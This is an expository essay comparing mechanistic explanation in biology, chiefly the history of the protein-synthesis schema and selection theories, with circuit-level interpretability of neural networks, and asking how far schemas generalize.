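# Mechanism schemas and the generalization of mechanistic explanations, from biology to neural network circuits

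## What mechanisms, schemas, sketches and circuits are

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do, and how they are organized in space and time. Biology textbooks explain the nerve impulse, the copying of DNA and the pumping of the heart this way. Since about 2020, some computer scientists have tried to explain artificial neural networks in the same way, by finding the parts inside a trained network that produce a given behaviour. Researchers in both fields study one case in detail and hope to learn something about many. Generalizing from one case needs a justification, which is harder to find for mechanisms than it was for the laws that philosophers of science used to put at the centre of explanation.

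On the older covering-law model, to explain an event is to derive it from a general law and the circumstances. Newton's first law covers every body on which no force acts, so anyone who accepts the law accepts it for all such bodies. With laws, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen remark in *Explanation*, "generalization is automatic". But many laws only describe a regularity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), one can derive from the gas law that a heated balloon will expand, but the law leaves out the explanation, which is that faster molecules strike the wall of the balloon harder.

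Biologists discover a mechanism in a particular organism or tissue, which they often choose for practical reasons. Much of the early work on nerve signals used the giant axon of the squid because it is large enough to handle easily. Many studies of how cells burn fuel used mitochondria from cow hearts because slaughterhouses could supply them. Neither was chosen for being typical, and biologists who look further do find differences, even between the liver and heart cells of the same cow. So they have to check case by case how far a mechanism generalizes.

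Bechtel and Abrahamsen suggest that researchers generalize mechanistic explanations much as people sort things into everyday categories. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat robins as typical birds and penguins as poor examples, and judge new cases by their similarity to the typical ones. Similarly, researchers compare the mechanism in a new organ or species with the one they first studied, and add the variations to the description. This account fits what biologists publish, but any two things are alike in endless respects, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen acknowledge that they have no rule for picking the ones that count. They observe only that scientists seem to have an intuitive sense of them. The philosopher Daniel Steel named a second difficulty, the extrapolator's circle. To know that a laboratory animal resembles humans in the relevant ways, a researcher seems to need to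 know the human mechanism already, which would make the animal unnecessary. Steel proposes comparing the two mechanisms only at a few key points. Telling those points from incidental ones takes a fairly exact idea of what a mechanism consists of.

### What a mechanism is

The usual starting point is still the definition in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to a termination condition. Entities are things, such as molecules, ions and cells. Activities are what entities do, and on this account they bring about change. For example, pneumonia clears up because of what penicillin does, rather than because of the penicillin as such. Organization covers the position, shape and orientation of the entities, as well as the order, rate and duration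 of the steps. Regularity means that the mechanism works the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions.

Later philosophers dropped the regularity requirement to include mechanisms that run only once. There is good reason to keep it when the question is generalization, but regularity implies only that a mechanism in one cell will run tomorrow as it ran today. It doesn't establish that a cell in another animal contains the same mechanism.

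Machamer and colleagues use the example of the voltage-gated sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Sodium channels depolarize the cell, meaning they make the inside less negative, by letting in positively charged sodium ions.

The set-up conditions include unequal sodium concentrations on the two sides of the membrane, a suitable temperature and acidity, and the absence of interfering drugs. They also include two features of the protein, a corkscrew-shaped stretch (the voltage gate) with evenly spaced positive charges and a hairpin turn (the pore lining) with its own pattern of charges. The last condition is a wave of depolarization spreading along the nerve fibre towards the channel.

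The intermediate activities begin when the spreading depolarization repels the positive charges on the corkscrew. The corkscrew rotates about its axis, opening a pore through the membrane. The protein bends and carries the hairpins into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium. Diffusion and electrical attraction drive sodium ions through the pore into the cell. The termination condition is a higher concentration of sodium inside the cell and a correspondingly higher voltage, which peaks at roughly +50 millivolts.

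Dividing a mechanism into a set-up, steps and an end is partly a matter of convenience. Scientists choose the set-up as one moment in a process already under way, and the separate steps are really one continuous movement. The end is placed where it is because neurobiologists regard the depolarization of the fibre's tip as a single unit of events. Bechtel and Abrahamsen object that defining a mechanism from start to finish draws attention to linear processes, even though a mechanism inside a larger one responds continuously to its surroundings.

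The description also mentions charges and rotation but not the quantum mechanics of a chemical bond. Machamer and colleagues call stopping at such a level "bottoming out". Mechanisms are nested. The opening of the channel is a component of depolarization, which is a component of signalling between nerve cells, which is a component of most of what a brain does. Researchers in each field stop at the level they find unproblematic for their purposes. Molecular biologists and neurobiologists generally stop at large molecules, smaller molecules and ions, and at a few kinds of activity: pushing, turning and fitting together; attracting, repelling and bonding; diffusing; and conducting electricity. The stopping level varies between fields and over time. A neurobiologist who studies behaviour may stop well above the molecules, and a discovery can lead researchers to stop at a lower level than before.

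### Schemas, sketches and scope

Scientists usually want to understand a type of mechanism, not just the mechanism of one channel in one cell. Machamer and colleagues introduced the term "mechanism schema" for an abstract description of such a type, which a scientist can fill in with known parts and activities. One way to make a schema is to remove detail from a well-studied instance, for example by replacing a particular DNA sequence with a variable that stands for any DNA sequence. Filling in a schema for a particular case is called instantiation. The sodium channel schema, instantiated for a given nerve cell, explains why that cell depolarized. Scientists can also use a schema to make predictions and plan experiments. When a prediction fails, they can often trace the failure to one component and revise only that component.

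A mechanism sketch is also abstract, but it has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. Words such as "activate" and "inhibit" often mark the gaps, as do boxes with question marks in them. The sentence "a rise in voltage opens something in the membrane, and sodium enters" is a schema if the scientist writing it knows about the charged corkscrew and leaves it out for brevity. Before anyone knew what the "something" was, the same sentence could only have been a sketch. The difference depends on what the writer knows, so a reader cannot always tell from the page whether a description is a schema or a sketch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, reasonably, that the division is too sharp, since completeness is a matter of degree.

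The distinction that matters most for generalization is between how abstract a schema is and how wide its scope is. Abstraction concerns the amount of detail in the description. Scope is the range of cases in which the schema can be instantiated. Machamer and colleagues illustrate the difference with three schemas for making proteins:

- DNA → RNA → protein holds for most protein synthesis in most species.
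- RNA → protein holds for some viruses that store their genes as RNA.
- RNA → DNA → RNA → protein holds for retroviruses.

All three are equally abstract, but only the first has a wide scope. A specific claim can also have a wide scope. The pairing of adenine with thymine is a rather specific chemical fact, but it holds for DNA almost everywhere.

It follows that nobody can widen the scope of a mechanism merely by describing it more vaguely. Removing detail does remove obstacles, since a description with fewer requirements rules out fewer cases. But whether further cases exist is a fact about the world, and someone has to go and look. (Leaving detail out is also different from idealization, which means putting in something known to be false in order to simplify.)

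### Networks, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers therefore choose the design and the data, but they don't write the resulting algorithm.

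Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one particular design, the transformer, and most current work on the insides of networks concerns it. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a long list of numbers. These lists enter what researchers call the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, each layer does no more than add to it:

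new total = old total + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position in the text separately. An attention head moves information between positions. At every position, the head computes three shorter lists of numbers from the stream, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query with the keys of the positions it can draw on, which in a language model are the same position and the earlier ones. It converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. This lets a head carry a name from the beginning of a sentence to its end. Because each component adds its output to the stream, that output can affect any later component, and a researcher can ask how much each component has contributed.

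A feature is something in a network's activations that stands for a recognizable property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the clearest early examples, found in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curved lines about 60 pixels in radius, each neuron to curves at a particular angle. But a single neuron can also respond to several different things, and one responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Researchers therefore now often look for features in combinations of neurons, that is, in directions in the space of activations.

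A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars. Its connections to the previous layer give positive weight to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and to car windows in the upper part. Much like the sodium channel, this circuit has entities (the detectors), activities (exciting and inhibiting), and a spatial organization it needs in order to work, since wheels above windows should not count as a car.

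However, the word "mechanism" has a slightly different meaning in the two literatures. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal workings, to causal mechanisms as defined in causal modelling. These are functions that turn some variables into others, governed by "lawlike regularities". Machamer and colleagues wanted to avoid laws and thought that input–output functions left out the activity. This last objection is weaker for networks, because their activity is arithmetic.

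It is also unclear where a mechanistic explanation of a neural network should bottom out. A researcher can know every multiplication in a network exactly, while no biologist knows a cell that completely, but a list of a billion multiplications doesn't explain how the network does what it does. The explanation has to stop at a higher level, which might consist of neurons, features, heads or something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of level as a hypothesis to test.

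Accounts of circuits can be sketches too. Given the text "ABABA", a language model will tend to predict "B". Part of the reason is the induction head, an attention head that works with other heads to find an earlier "A" and attend to the token after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a full account would also have to cover how the model recognizes a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting "B". If productive continuity from set-up to termination is read strictly, the usual account therefore has gaps at its start and end.

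The standard experiment for finding circuits is patching. A researcher runs the network on an input that it handles correctly and stores the activations, then runs it on an altered input that spoils the answer. The researcher repeats the second run with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart and measures how far this restores the correct answer. Suppose the correct word scores 3 points above a wrong one on the good input and 1 point below it on the altered input. If a patch raises the difference to 2, it has restored three of the four points lost, or 75 percent. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports this experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with patches at all 12 layers for each of 15 positions in the text.

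Patching is the same sort of experiment as blocking a channel with a drug and watching the voltage. Both show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song at once, yet song recovers after permanent damage to the region, because the sudden silence had upset other regions downstream. The reverse happens in neural networks, where later components sometimes make up for part of the loss after a researcher disables an attention head. The measured effect therefore combines the component's own contribution with the rest of the network's reaction. A circuit based on patching alone may show where to look but little about what happens there. In the vocabulary of Machamer and colleagues, such a circuit lists entities but lacks many of the activities.

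### The universality hypothesis

Whether circuits generalize at all is an open question. The universality hypothesis, the last of three claims about neural networks in *Zoom In*, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and modelled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues described their own evidence for universality as "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks of different design, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. These are simple features from the early layers, where agreement between networks is least surprising.

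They asked whether it would make sense to study cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different contents. If universality is mostly false, they said, researchers would do better to concentrate on the few networks that matter most to society, and hope that these stop changing every year.

The universality hypothesis now has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, perhaps encoded differently. The strong form is that their internal representations converge as well. Both are claims of the same wide scope, but the weak form is about a fairly abstract schema and the strong form about a much more detailed one. Barez and colleagues find more support for the weak form, but still count universality among the field's hypotheses that nobody has rigorously proven.

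Evidence about a mechanism in a cell or a network has to settle three questions. The first is whether the mechanism recurs, which one well-dissected case cannot show. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) compared small networks trained on the same algebraic tasks and concluded that taking single networks apart was "insufficient" for understanding network behaviour in general.

Biologists can explain why a mechanism recurs across species by common descent or by similar pressures acting on unrelated lineages. Two networks that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor, so any similarity between them must come from what their designs, data and training share. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms networks learn, and have done less to explain why those mechanisms form. Without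 such an explanation, finding the same mechanism in several networks is only weak evidence that the next network will have it.

Some circuits seem to keep their algorithm from one model to another while the attention heads that carry it out change. A schema that leaves out the heads covers both models, but an engineer who wants to correct a fault in one of them still has to find out which heads to alter.

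## How protein synthesis became a general schema

Biologists pieced together the schema DNA → RNA → protein in the 1950s and early 1960s from work on rats, rabbits, bacteria and viruses, rather than by describing one cell in full and then removing detail. Many of them expected the schema to hold for all living things before they knew how it worked.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty kinds. A typical chain has a couple of hundred of them, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in the cell. Genes are made of DNA, a chain of four kinds of unit called bases: A, T, G and C. RNA is chemically similar to DNA but has U in place of T. Weak electrical attractions called hydrogen bonds pair A with T or U, and G with C. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out that DNA consists of two paired strands wound into a double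 helix. By then biochemists knew that joining amino acids takes energy, but nobody knew how a cell puts them in the right order.

### Two sketches with different gaps

In 1953, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that starts with the cell producing ATP, the molecule that powers much of its chemistry. The cell uses ATP to activate amino acids, which makes them ready to react. The amino acids then join into a chain at the microsomes, small particles that biochemists obtained by breaking cells open and spinning the contents in a centrifuge. (Microsomes later turned out to be ribosomes with other parts of the cell attached.) Machamer and colleagues class the diagram as an incomplete sketch because it includes nothing that could determine the order of the amino acids. Biochemists knew that microsomes contained RNA, but the diagram leaves it out.

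Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, traces the gap to the schema that biochemists started from. They typically explained how cells build a substance with a general reaction schema:

reactants + energy + enzymes → high-energy intermediate + enzymes → product

Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular reactions. The schema includes only reactants, products and enzymes, but a molecule that was none of these turned out to put the amino acids in order. Zamecnik's group had extended a schema that worked elsewhere to a case it only partly fitted.

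In *On Protein Synthesis* (1958), Crick quotes the biochemist Alexander Dounce's argument that enzymes alone could not explain how the amino acids in proteins are put in order. Enzymes are themselves proteins, so if enzymes ordered the amino acids of every protein, each enzyme would need other enzymes to order its own amino acids, and so on without end.

Watson's diagram of February 1954 starts from the genes instead. It builds on a proposal by the cosmologist George Gamow, who had read about the double helix the summer before and thought that proteins might form directly on it. Gamow saw a row of diamond-shaped holes along the helix, with a base at each corner, and suggested that each amino acid fits one shape of hole. Stegmann (2016), in *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*, a study of published and private papers from these years, explains that three bases determine a hole's shape because the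 fourth is the partner of one of them. If the direction a hole faces doesn't matter, the paired corners can be A–T or G–C and the other two can hold ten combinations of bases, which gives twenty shapes.

Watson knew of biochemical evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, so he moved the holes to RNA. In his version, the order of bases in the RNA determines the shapes of successive holes. Amino acids drop into the holes that fit them, and neighbours then bond into a chain. This sketch was wrong and left out the energy supply, but it included the ordering step that Zamecnik's lacked.

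### From holes to adaptors

Gamow's version failed first. Neighbouring holes shared bases, so the triplets for successive amino acids overlapped, and 1,000 bases would specify 998 amino acids. Each triplet shares two of its three bases with the next one, so only four triplets can follow it, which restricts which amino acids can be neighbours. Crick notes that the known amino acid sequences of insulin were enough to refute Gamow's code, and in 1957 Sydney Brenner showed that known sequences ruled out every overlapping triplet code.

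By then, Crick had made Gamow's proposal more abstract. According to Stegmann, Crick's version dropped the diamond-shaped holes but kept the overlapping triplets. Objections about the shape of the holes therefore no longer applied, but Brenner's argument still refuted it because it included the false assumption that triplets overlap.

Watson took the RNA in ribosomes, which is most of a cell's RNA, to be the template for proteins. The evidence against his version came from Moscow, where Belozersky and Spirin compared the proportions of the bases in the DNA and RNA of many species of bacteria (*A Correlation between the Compositions of Deoxyribonucleic and Ribonucleic Acids*, 1958). The DNA ranged from very rich in A and T to very rich in G and C, but the RNA varied only slightly. They concluded that most of a cell's RNA seemed to be independent of its DNA.

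Belozersky and Spirin measured only the proportions of bases, but Machamer and colleagues report this as a finding about base sequences, and argue that similar ribosomes could not have had holes different enough to make different proteins. RNA molecules with the same proportions of bases can have them in entirely different orders, so their holes could still have differed. The measurements did make it hard to believe that most of the RNA was a copy of the genes, since a copy should have had roughly the same proportions as the DNA. This was a problem for any theory that put the template in ribosomal RNA, with or without holes. The phrase "the greater part" also left room for a small fraction of RNA that did match the DNA.

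Crick also had a chemical objection to the holes, which he set out in a private note in 1955, according to *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology* (Cobb, 2017). RNA mainly has sites for hydrogen bonds, and every attempt to build it into twenty suitable cavities had failed. Crick therefore supposed that an amino acid never touches the template. Instead, a small "adaptor" molecule carries it there and pairs with the bases of the RNA. A special enzyme attaches each amino acid to its own adaptor. Enzymes therefore do the hard task of telling apart similar amino acids, such as leucine and valine, and they are better suited to it than RNA.

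The adaptors were real, although Crick did not recognize them at first. Mahlon Hoagland, Zamecnik and Mary Stephenson, who were working backwards from the finished protein, had found radioactive amino acids attached to small RNA molecules. Crick, who was reasoning forwards from DNA, thought that these molecules were too long to find their places on the template quickly, and guessed that the cell chopped them into pieces three bases long. In fact the molecules were the adaptors, now called transfer RNA.

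In 1958, Crick still located the template for protein synthesis in the microsomal particles, now called ribosomes. Cobb dates the identification of messenger RNA to the summer of 1960. In one of the experiments published in 1961, Brenner, François Jacob and Matthew Meselson infected bacteria with a virus and found that new, short-lived RNA attached to ribosomes the bacteria had made before the infection. The ribosomes were therefore general-purpose machinery, and the RNA passing through them determined which protein they made.

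In the finished account, the cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA, which binds to a ribosome. Transfer RNAs bring activated amino acids and pair with the messenger RNA, three bases at a time, through hydrogen bonds. The ribosome holds neighbouring amino acids in position so that they bond. This account kept Zamecnik's activation step but replaced Watson's idea of fitting into holes with hydrogen bonding.

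The remaining gap was the table that assigns triplets of bases to amino acids. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel had proposed an elegant solution. Nothing marks where one triplet ends and the next begins, so they asked how many of the 64 possible triplets could stand for amino acids if a reading that started one or two bases late never produced a meaningful triplet.

- AAA cannot have a meaning, since AAAAAA reads the same from the wrong start. The same goes for the other three triplets of identical bases, which leaves 60.
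- The 60 fall into sets of three such as ACG, CGA and GAC. Only one member of each set can have a meaning, because ACGACG contains the other two when read from the wrong start.
- Sixty divided by three is twenty.

In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei found that an RNA made only of U caused a bacterial extract to string together the amino acid phenylalanine, so a triplet of identical bases did code for an amino acid. Two incompatible proposals, Gamow's holes and this "comma-less" code, had each yielded exactly the number of amino acids found in nature. Stegmann classes all the codes proposed in the 1950s as mechanism sketches, and all of them turned out to be false.

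### Crick's dogma and Watson's diagram

Many textbooks call DNA → RNA → protein the central dogma of molecular biology. Crick, who coined the term, meant something else by it.

Crick relied on two principles in 1958 and admitted that the direct evidence for both was "negligible". According to the sequence hypothesis, the order of bases in a piece of DNA or RNA is a code for the order of amino acids in a protein. The central dogma was that "once 'information' has passed into protein it cannot get out again". Crick used "information" to mean only the exact order of the bases or amino acids.

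DNA, RNA and protein allow nine possible transfers of sequence information, counting transfers from each type of molecule to itself. Crick (1970), in *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, explained how he had sorted them in the 1950s and proposed a new classification:

| Transfer | Status in the 1950s | Status in 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA → DNA, DNA → RNA, RNA → protein | some evidence | general: can occur in all cells |
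| RNA → RNA | some evidence, from viruses | special: absent from most cells |
| RNA → DNA, DNA → protein | no evidence, but possible | special: absent from most cells |
| protein → protein, protein → RNA, protein → DNA | presumed never to occur | presumed never to occur |

Crick's 1970 classification sorts the transfers by scope. The old classification gave DNA → RNA and RNA → RNA the same status because there was evidence for both. Crick separated them because DNA → RNA occurs in all kinds of cell, while RNA → RNA, as far as anyone knew, occurred only in cells infected by certain viruses. He also allowed for minor exceptions to the general transfers, such as immature red blood cells in mammals, which probably make neither DNA nor RNA. He did not think such cases should count against the classification of those transfers as general.

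Watson's diagram, from a 1965 textbook, has an arrow from DNA to RNA labelled "transcription", an arrow from RNA to protein labelled "translation", and a loop for the duplication of DNA. It is a mechanism schema, so a biologist can fill in a particular DNA sequence and predict the order of amino acids in the protein. Crick's dogma cannot be used this way, because it rules out some mechanisms without describing one. It is also easier to refute. A schema for most protein synthesis in most species can still hold despite a few exceptions, but Crick wrote that a single type of present-day cell that carried out any of the three forbidden transfers would "shake the whole intellectual basis of molecular biology". By contrast, a cell that used RNA for its genes and had no DNA would be of great interest but easy to accommodate.

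Crick had reasons for forbidding those three transfers. Protein cannot copy itself by pairing as DNA does. To make RNA from protein, a cell would have to reverse translation, and the translation machinery is so complex that it was unlikely to work backwards. The cell would need a second set of machinery, and nobody had seen a trace of one. These arguments about mechanisms support a generalization about all cells better than a list of cells in which nobody has seen the transfer, but they show only that reverse translation is unlikely. Asimov Press' *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood*, an article by the zoologist Matthew Cobb, reports that Crick imagined in 2002 how reverse translation might have evolved, with one triplet for each amino acid reserved for it.

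### What the exceptions changed

The tobacco mosaic virus consists of RNA in a protein coat and has no DNA. In 1956 Alfred Gierer and Gerhard Schramm infected plants with its RNA alone. Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat then combined the RNA of one strain with the protein of another. The new viruses that formed in the infected plant closely resembled the strain that had supplied the RNA. If that strain's protein lacked the amino acid histidine, so did the offspring's, although the plant had never been in contact with that strain's protein.

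RNA viruses make proteins without any DNA stage, so they narrowed the scope of Watson's schema, but it remained correct for the cells it does cover. They did not affect Crick's dogma, and Crick derived a prediction from it. An RNA virus has to make new RNA with the old sequence, and the dogma rules out recovering that sequence from the viral protein, so either RNA → RNA or RNA → DNA must occur in an infected cell.

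The scope of a schema depends on whether a missing stage is left out for brevity or is absent from the mechanism. RNA → protein, the schema for these viruses, has no DNA stage. If a biologist leaves DNA out only for brevity, the schema describes a step in almost all protein synthesis, and its scope is even wider than that of the full schema, DNA → RNA → protein. If the biologist means that the mechanism begins with RNA, the schema excludes every ordinary cell. Machamer and colleagues intend the second reading, so RNA → protein has a much narrower scope than the full schema, although the two are equally abstract.

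The virologist Howard Temin worked on the Rous sarcoma virus, an RNA virus that infects chickens, and found that it stopped reproducing when he blocked DNA synthesis. In the 1960s he proposed that the virus copies its RNA into DNA. In 1970 he and David Baltimore independently found the enzyme that does this, reverse transcriptase, and *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Central dogma reversed". Crick replied that he had never ruled out this transfer. RNA → DNA was on his list of possible transfers, so his dogma was intact. Watson's schema did lose some more of its scope, because retroviruses such as this one need the longer schema RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. The transfer has since proved more common than anyone knew in 1970. For example, many animal cells use a similar enzyme, telomerase, to rebuild the ends of their chromosomes from an RNA template.

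Splicing changed the content of the schema. In 1977 groups led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts discovered that a messenger RNA can match several separate stretches of DNA. The cell first copies the whole region, then cuts out the parts in between, called introns, and joins the rest. Most human genes work this way. Describing messenger RNA as a straight copy of the gene was adequate for bacteria, but for animals and plants the schema needed new entities (the cutting machinery) and new activities (cutting and joining). Cells can also join the pieces in different combinations, so the DNA sequence alone does not determine which protein a particular cell makes. The summary "DNA → RNA → protein" still held, but only because "RNA" now covered both the initial copy and the spliced messenger. Splicing also did not contradict Crick's central dogma, which says that sequence information cannot pass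 out of a protein. Asimov Press reports that when Crick heard in 2003 that Sharp planned a talk on exceptions to the central dogma, he wrote that he knew of exceptions only to Watson's version, which he suggested calling "Watson's Dogma".

The table of triplets varies slightly. In 1979 researchers found that UGA, which marks the end of a protein in the standard code, stands for the amino acid tryptophan in human mitochondria. Some single-celled organisms have other small differences. These findings narrowed the scope of any schema that includes the standard table, but DNA → RNA → protein and Crick's dogma still held because neither specifies which triplet stands for which amino acid.

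Prions looked like the most serious threat to the central dogma. They are infectious proteins that cause diseases such as scrapie in sheep, and in 1970 Crick mentioned the unsolved chemistry of the scrapie agent as a reason not to be dogmatic. Later research showed that a misfolded prion protein makes normal copies of the same protein misfold too, which changes their shape but not their amino acid sequence. Crick had defined information as sequence in 1958, before anyone understood prions, so his supporters did not have to redefine the term to save the dogma. Prions do count against another of his assumptions, however. He thought it likely that amino acid sequence alone determines how a protein folds, though he expected some exceptions, but a prion and its normal counterpart have the same sequence and different shapes.

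### Why the schema could cover so many cases

Crick and his colleagues began with little evidence that protein synthesis was the same everywhere. Crick later recalled a "boundless optimism" that the basic concepts were simple and probably much the same in all living things. This expectation shaped the theory from the start. For example, Crick and Watson reduced the miscellany of amino acids in biochemistry textbooks to a standard set of twenty by treating the rest as later modifications or abnormalities.

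Researchers worked out protein synthesis by studying different organisms, which tested the expectation that the mechanism was general. Zamecnik's group studied rat liver, and others studied immature red blood cells from rabbits. Evidence that RNA can specify a protein came from a tobacco virus, and the messenger was found in infected bacteria. An adaptor known from rats and a messenger known from bacteria would fit into one mechanism only if rats and bacteria made proteins in much the same way. Their fit was therefore evidence that the mechanism had a wide scope, which even a thorough study of rat liver alone could not have provided.

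By the time Crick wrote in 1957, researchers had also found RNA-rich particles in every kind of cell they had examined, including plants, yeast and bacteria, and activating enzymes in various animal tissues and widely among bacteria. This did not prove that the particles worked the same way everywhere, but a species without them would have been a clear counterexample. Biologists later explained by common descent why species share so much of this machinery.

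The most direct test is to move part of the mechanism from one species to another. Bacteria can make human insulin from DNA that codes for the human protein, which would be impossible if they translated triplets very differently from human cells. But the DNA must not contain introns, because bacteria lack the machinery that removes them from human RNA. The schema DNA → RNA → protein holds for both bacteria and humans partly because it leaves out this step, so nobody could have predicted the difficulty from the schema alone.

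Reverse transcriptase shows the risk of extending a mechanism without testing whether it applies to the new case. Its discovery gave biologists a new component for their hypotheses, and Darden describes two that relied on it. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues suggested that bacteria under stress might make many variants of an RNA, somehow identify a successful one, and use reverse transcriptase to copy it back into their DNA. This would have explained why the bacteria seemed to produce useful mutations when they needed them, but later experiments showed that reverse transcriptase was not involved. A decade later Edward Steele and colleagues proposed that viruses carry improved antibody genes from immune cells to sperm or egg cells, where reverse transcriptase adds them to the DNA that offspring inherit. There was little evidence for this when Darden wrote.

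## Three other schemas that spread from one case to many

Protein synthesis may have been an easy case, since all living things inherited much the same machinery for it. Biologists have also extended schemas for selection, gene control and the way cells make their main fuel to new cases. They had to drop different details each time, and philosophers disagree about whether selection is a mechanism at all.

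### Selection

In 1859 Charles Darwin explained how organisms come to fit their surroundings. Members of a species vary, and they produce more offspring than can survive. Those with a helpful variation are more likely to survive and breed, and their offspring tend to inherit it, so the population slowly changes.

Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, looked for the structure that Darwin's theory shares with a theory about antibodies and a theory about the brain. Their schema has variables where Darwin had animals and plants:

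1. A set of individuals exists in some environment. Some of them have a property P and the others lack it.
2. The individuals interact with the environment, and having P changes how they do so.
3. A critical factor F in the environment makes this difference matter, so that individuals with P benefit and those without it suffer.
4. Individuals with P may then reproduce more, or something associated with them may.
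5. Benefits may build up over a longer period.

In the textbook example, the individuals are peppered moths living near coal-burning plants. P is dark colour and F is the soot on the trees, which makes dark moths harder for birds to see. The schema lists F separately because a difference in P matters only in some environments. For example, toads with longer tongues can catch insects farther away, but where insects are plentiful, every toad gets enough to eat. Darden and Cain also separate benefit from reproduction. A breeder who wants grapes with few seeds picks the least fertile vines and then grows more of them.

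Immunologists faced a problem similar to Darwin's. The body can make antibodies, proteins that bind to foreign substances (antigens), even against antigens it has never encountered. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that the antigen acts as a template on which the body shapes a matching antibody. Darden and Cain call such theories instructive, because the environment supplies the form and no stock of variants has to exist beforehand.

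In 1955 Niels Jerne proposed a selective theory in which the body already contains a great variety of antibodies, an antigen attaches to those that happen to fit, and a cell that swallows the pair starts making more of that antibody. Macfarlane Burnet objected in 1957 that nobody had ever seen a protein prompt a cell to make copies of it. He therefore proposed that the variation is among cells rather than free antibody molecules. Each lymphocyte, a kind of white blood cell, makes one type of antibody and has a matching site on its surface. An antigen activates only the cells whose sites fit it, and those cells multiply into clones that release the antibody. Enough of them remain after the infection for the body to respond faster next time.

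The likeness to Darwin's theory made Burnet's more plausible, but Darden and Cain say that such plausibility is no substitute for evidence from the new field. Some of that evidence came as early as 1958, when Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg exposed rats to two strains of bacteria, tested single cells, and found that each active cell made antibodies against only one strain. Pauling's template theory became untenable when biologists learned that RNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein.

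The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman applied the same idea to the brain in 1978. He proposed that many groups of neurons with different internal connections can respond to the same signal, and that repeated signals strengthen the groups that respond best. When Darden and Cain filled in their schema for this case, they had nothing to put for P or F. Edelman's theory was still a sketch, because he had not said what makes some connections suit a signal better than others. The groups also don't reproduce, so Darden and Cain had to widen step 4 to "reproduction or amplification or reinforcement".

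### Is selection a mechanism?

Skipper and Millstein (2004), in *Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms*, compared natural selection with two leading definitions of a mechanism, including that of Machamer and colleagues, and concluded that it fits neither. They thought philosophers of mechanism could accommodate natural selection, but not with these definitions. Havstad (2011), in *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism*, lists their three objections. First, natural selection isn't organized in the way the definitions require. Second, the definitions' notions of activity and interaction don't capture how one stage of selection leads to the next. Third, selection isn't regular, because identical populations in identical environments would probably evolve somewhat differently.

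Most of the replies concern regularity. Benjamin Barros argued in 2008 that a mechanism can be probabilistic, and that selection qualifies if it works the same way more than half the time. DesAutels (2016), in *Natural selection and mechanistic regularity*, distinguishes a regular process from a regular product. Protein synthesis, an accepted mechanism, makes thousands of different proteins by the same steps. On this view, the steps of selection are regular too.

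Pérez-González and Luque, in *Evolutionary Causes as Mechanisms*, question whether selection is irregular. The standard equations of population genetics treat selection as deterministic, and biologists usually attribute the variation in results to genetic drift, the effect of chance in finite populations. In 1957 Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky kept twenty populations of fruit flies under similar conditions. They founded ten with about 4,000 flies and ten with about 20, and the results varied more among the populations with few founders. This weakens the objection that selection is irregular, but anyone who wants to call every cause of evolution a mechanism still has to account for drift.

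Havstad's own objection matters more for generalization. Barros described a particular case, in which crabs crush snails with high-spired shells more easily than snails with low-spired ones, and then removed the crabs and the snails to get a general account. The result is a source of selective pressure acting on a varied population, which also describes a sieve that retains large grains or a person picking black marbles out of a bowl. By contrast, chemists can identify DNA, RNA and protein without knowing their roles in the mechanism. Havstad compares selection with respiration. Mammals use lungs, fish use gills and insects use openings called spiracles, so a schema for all of them would contain little more than something that breathes and something it breathes.

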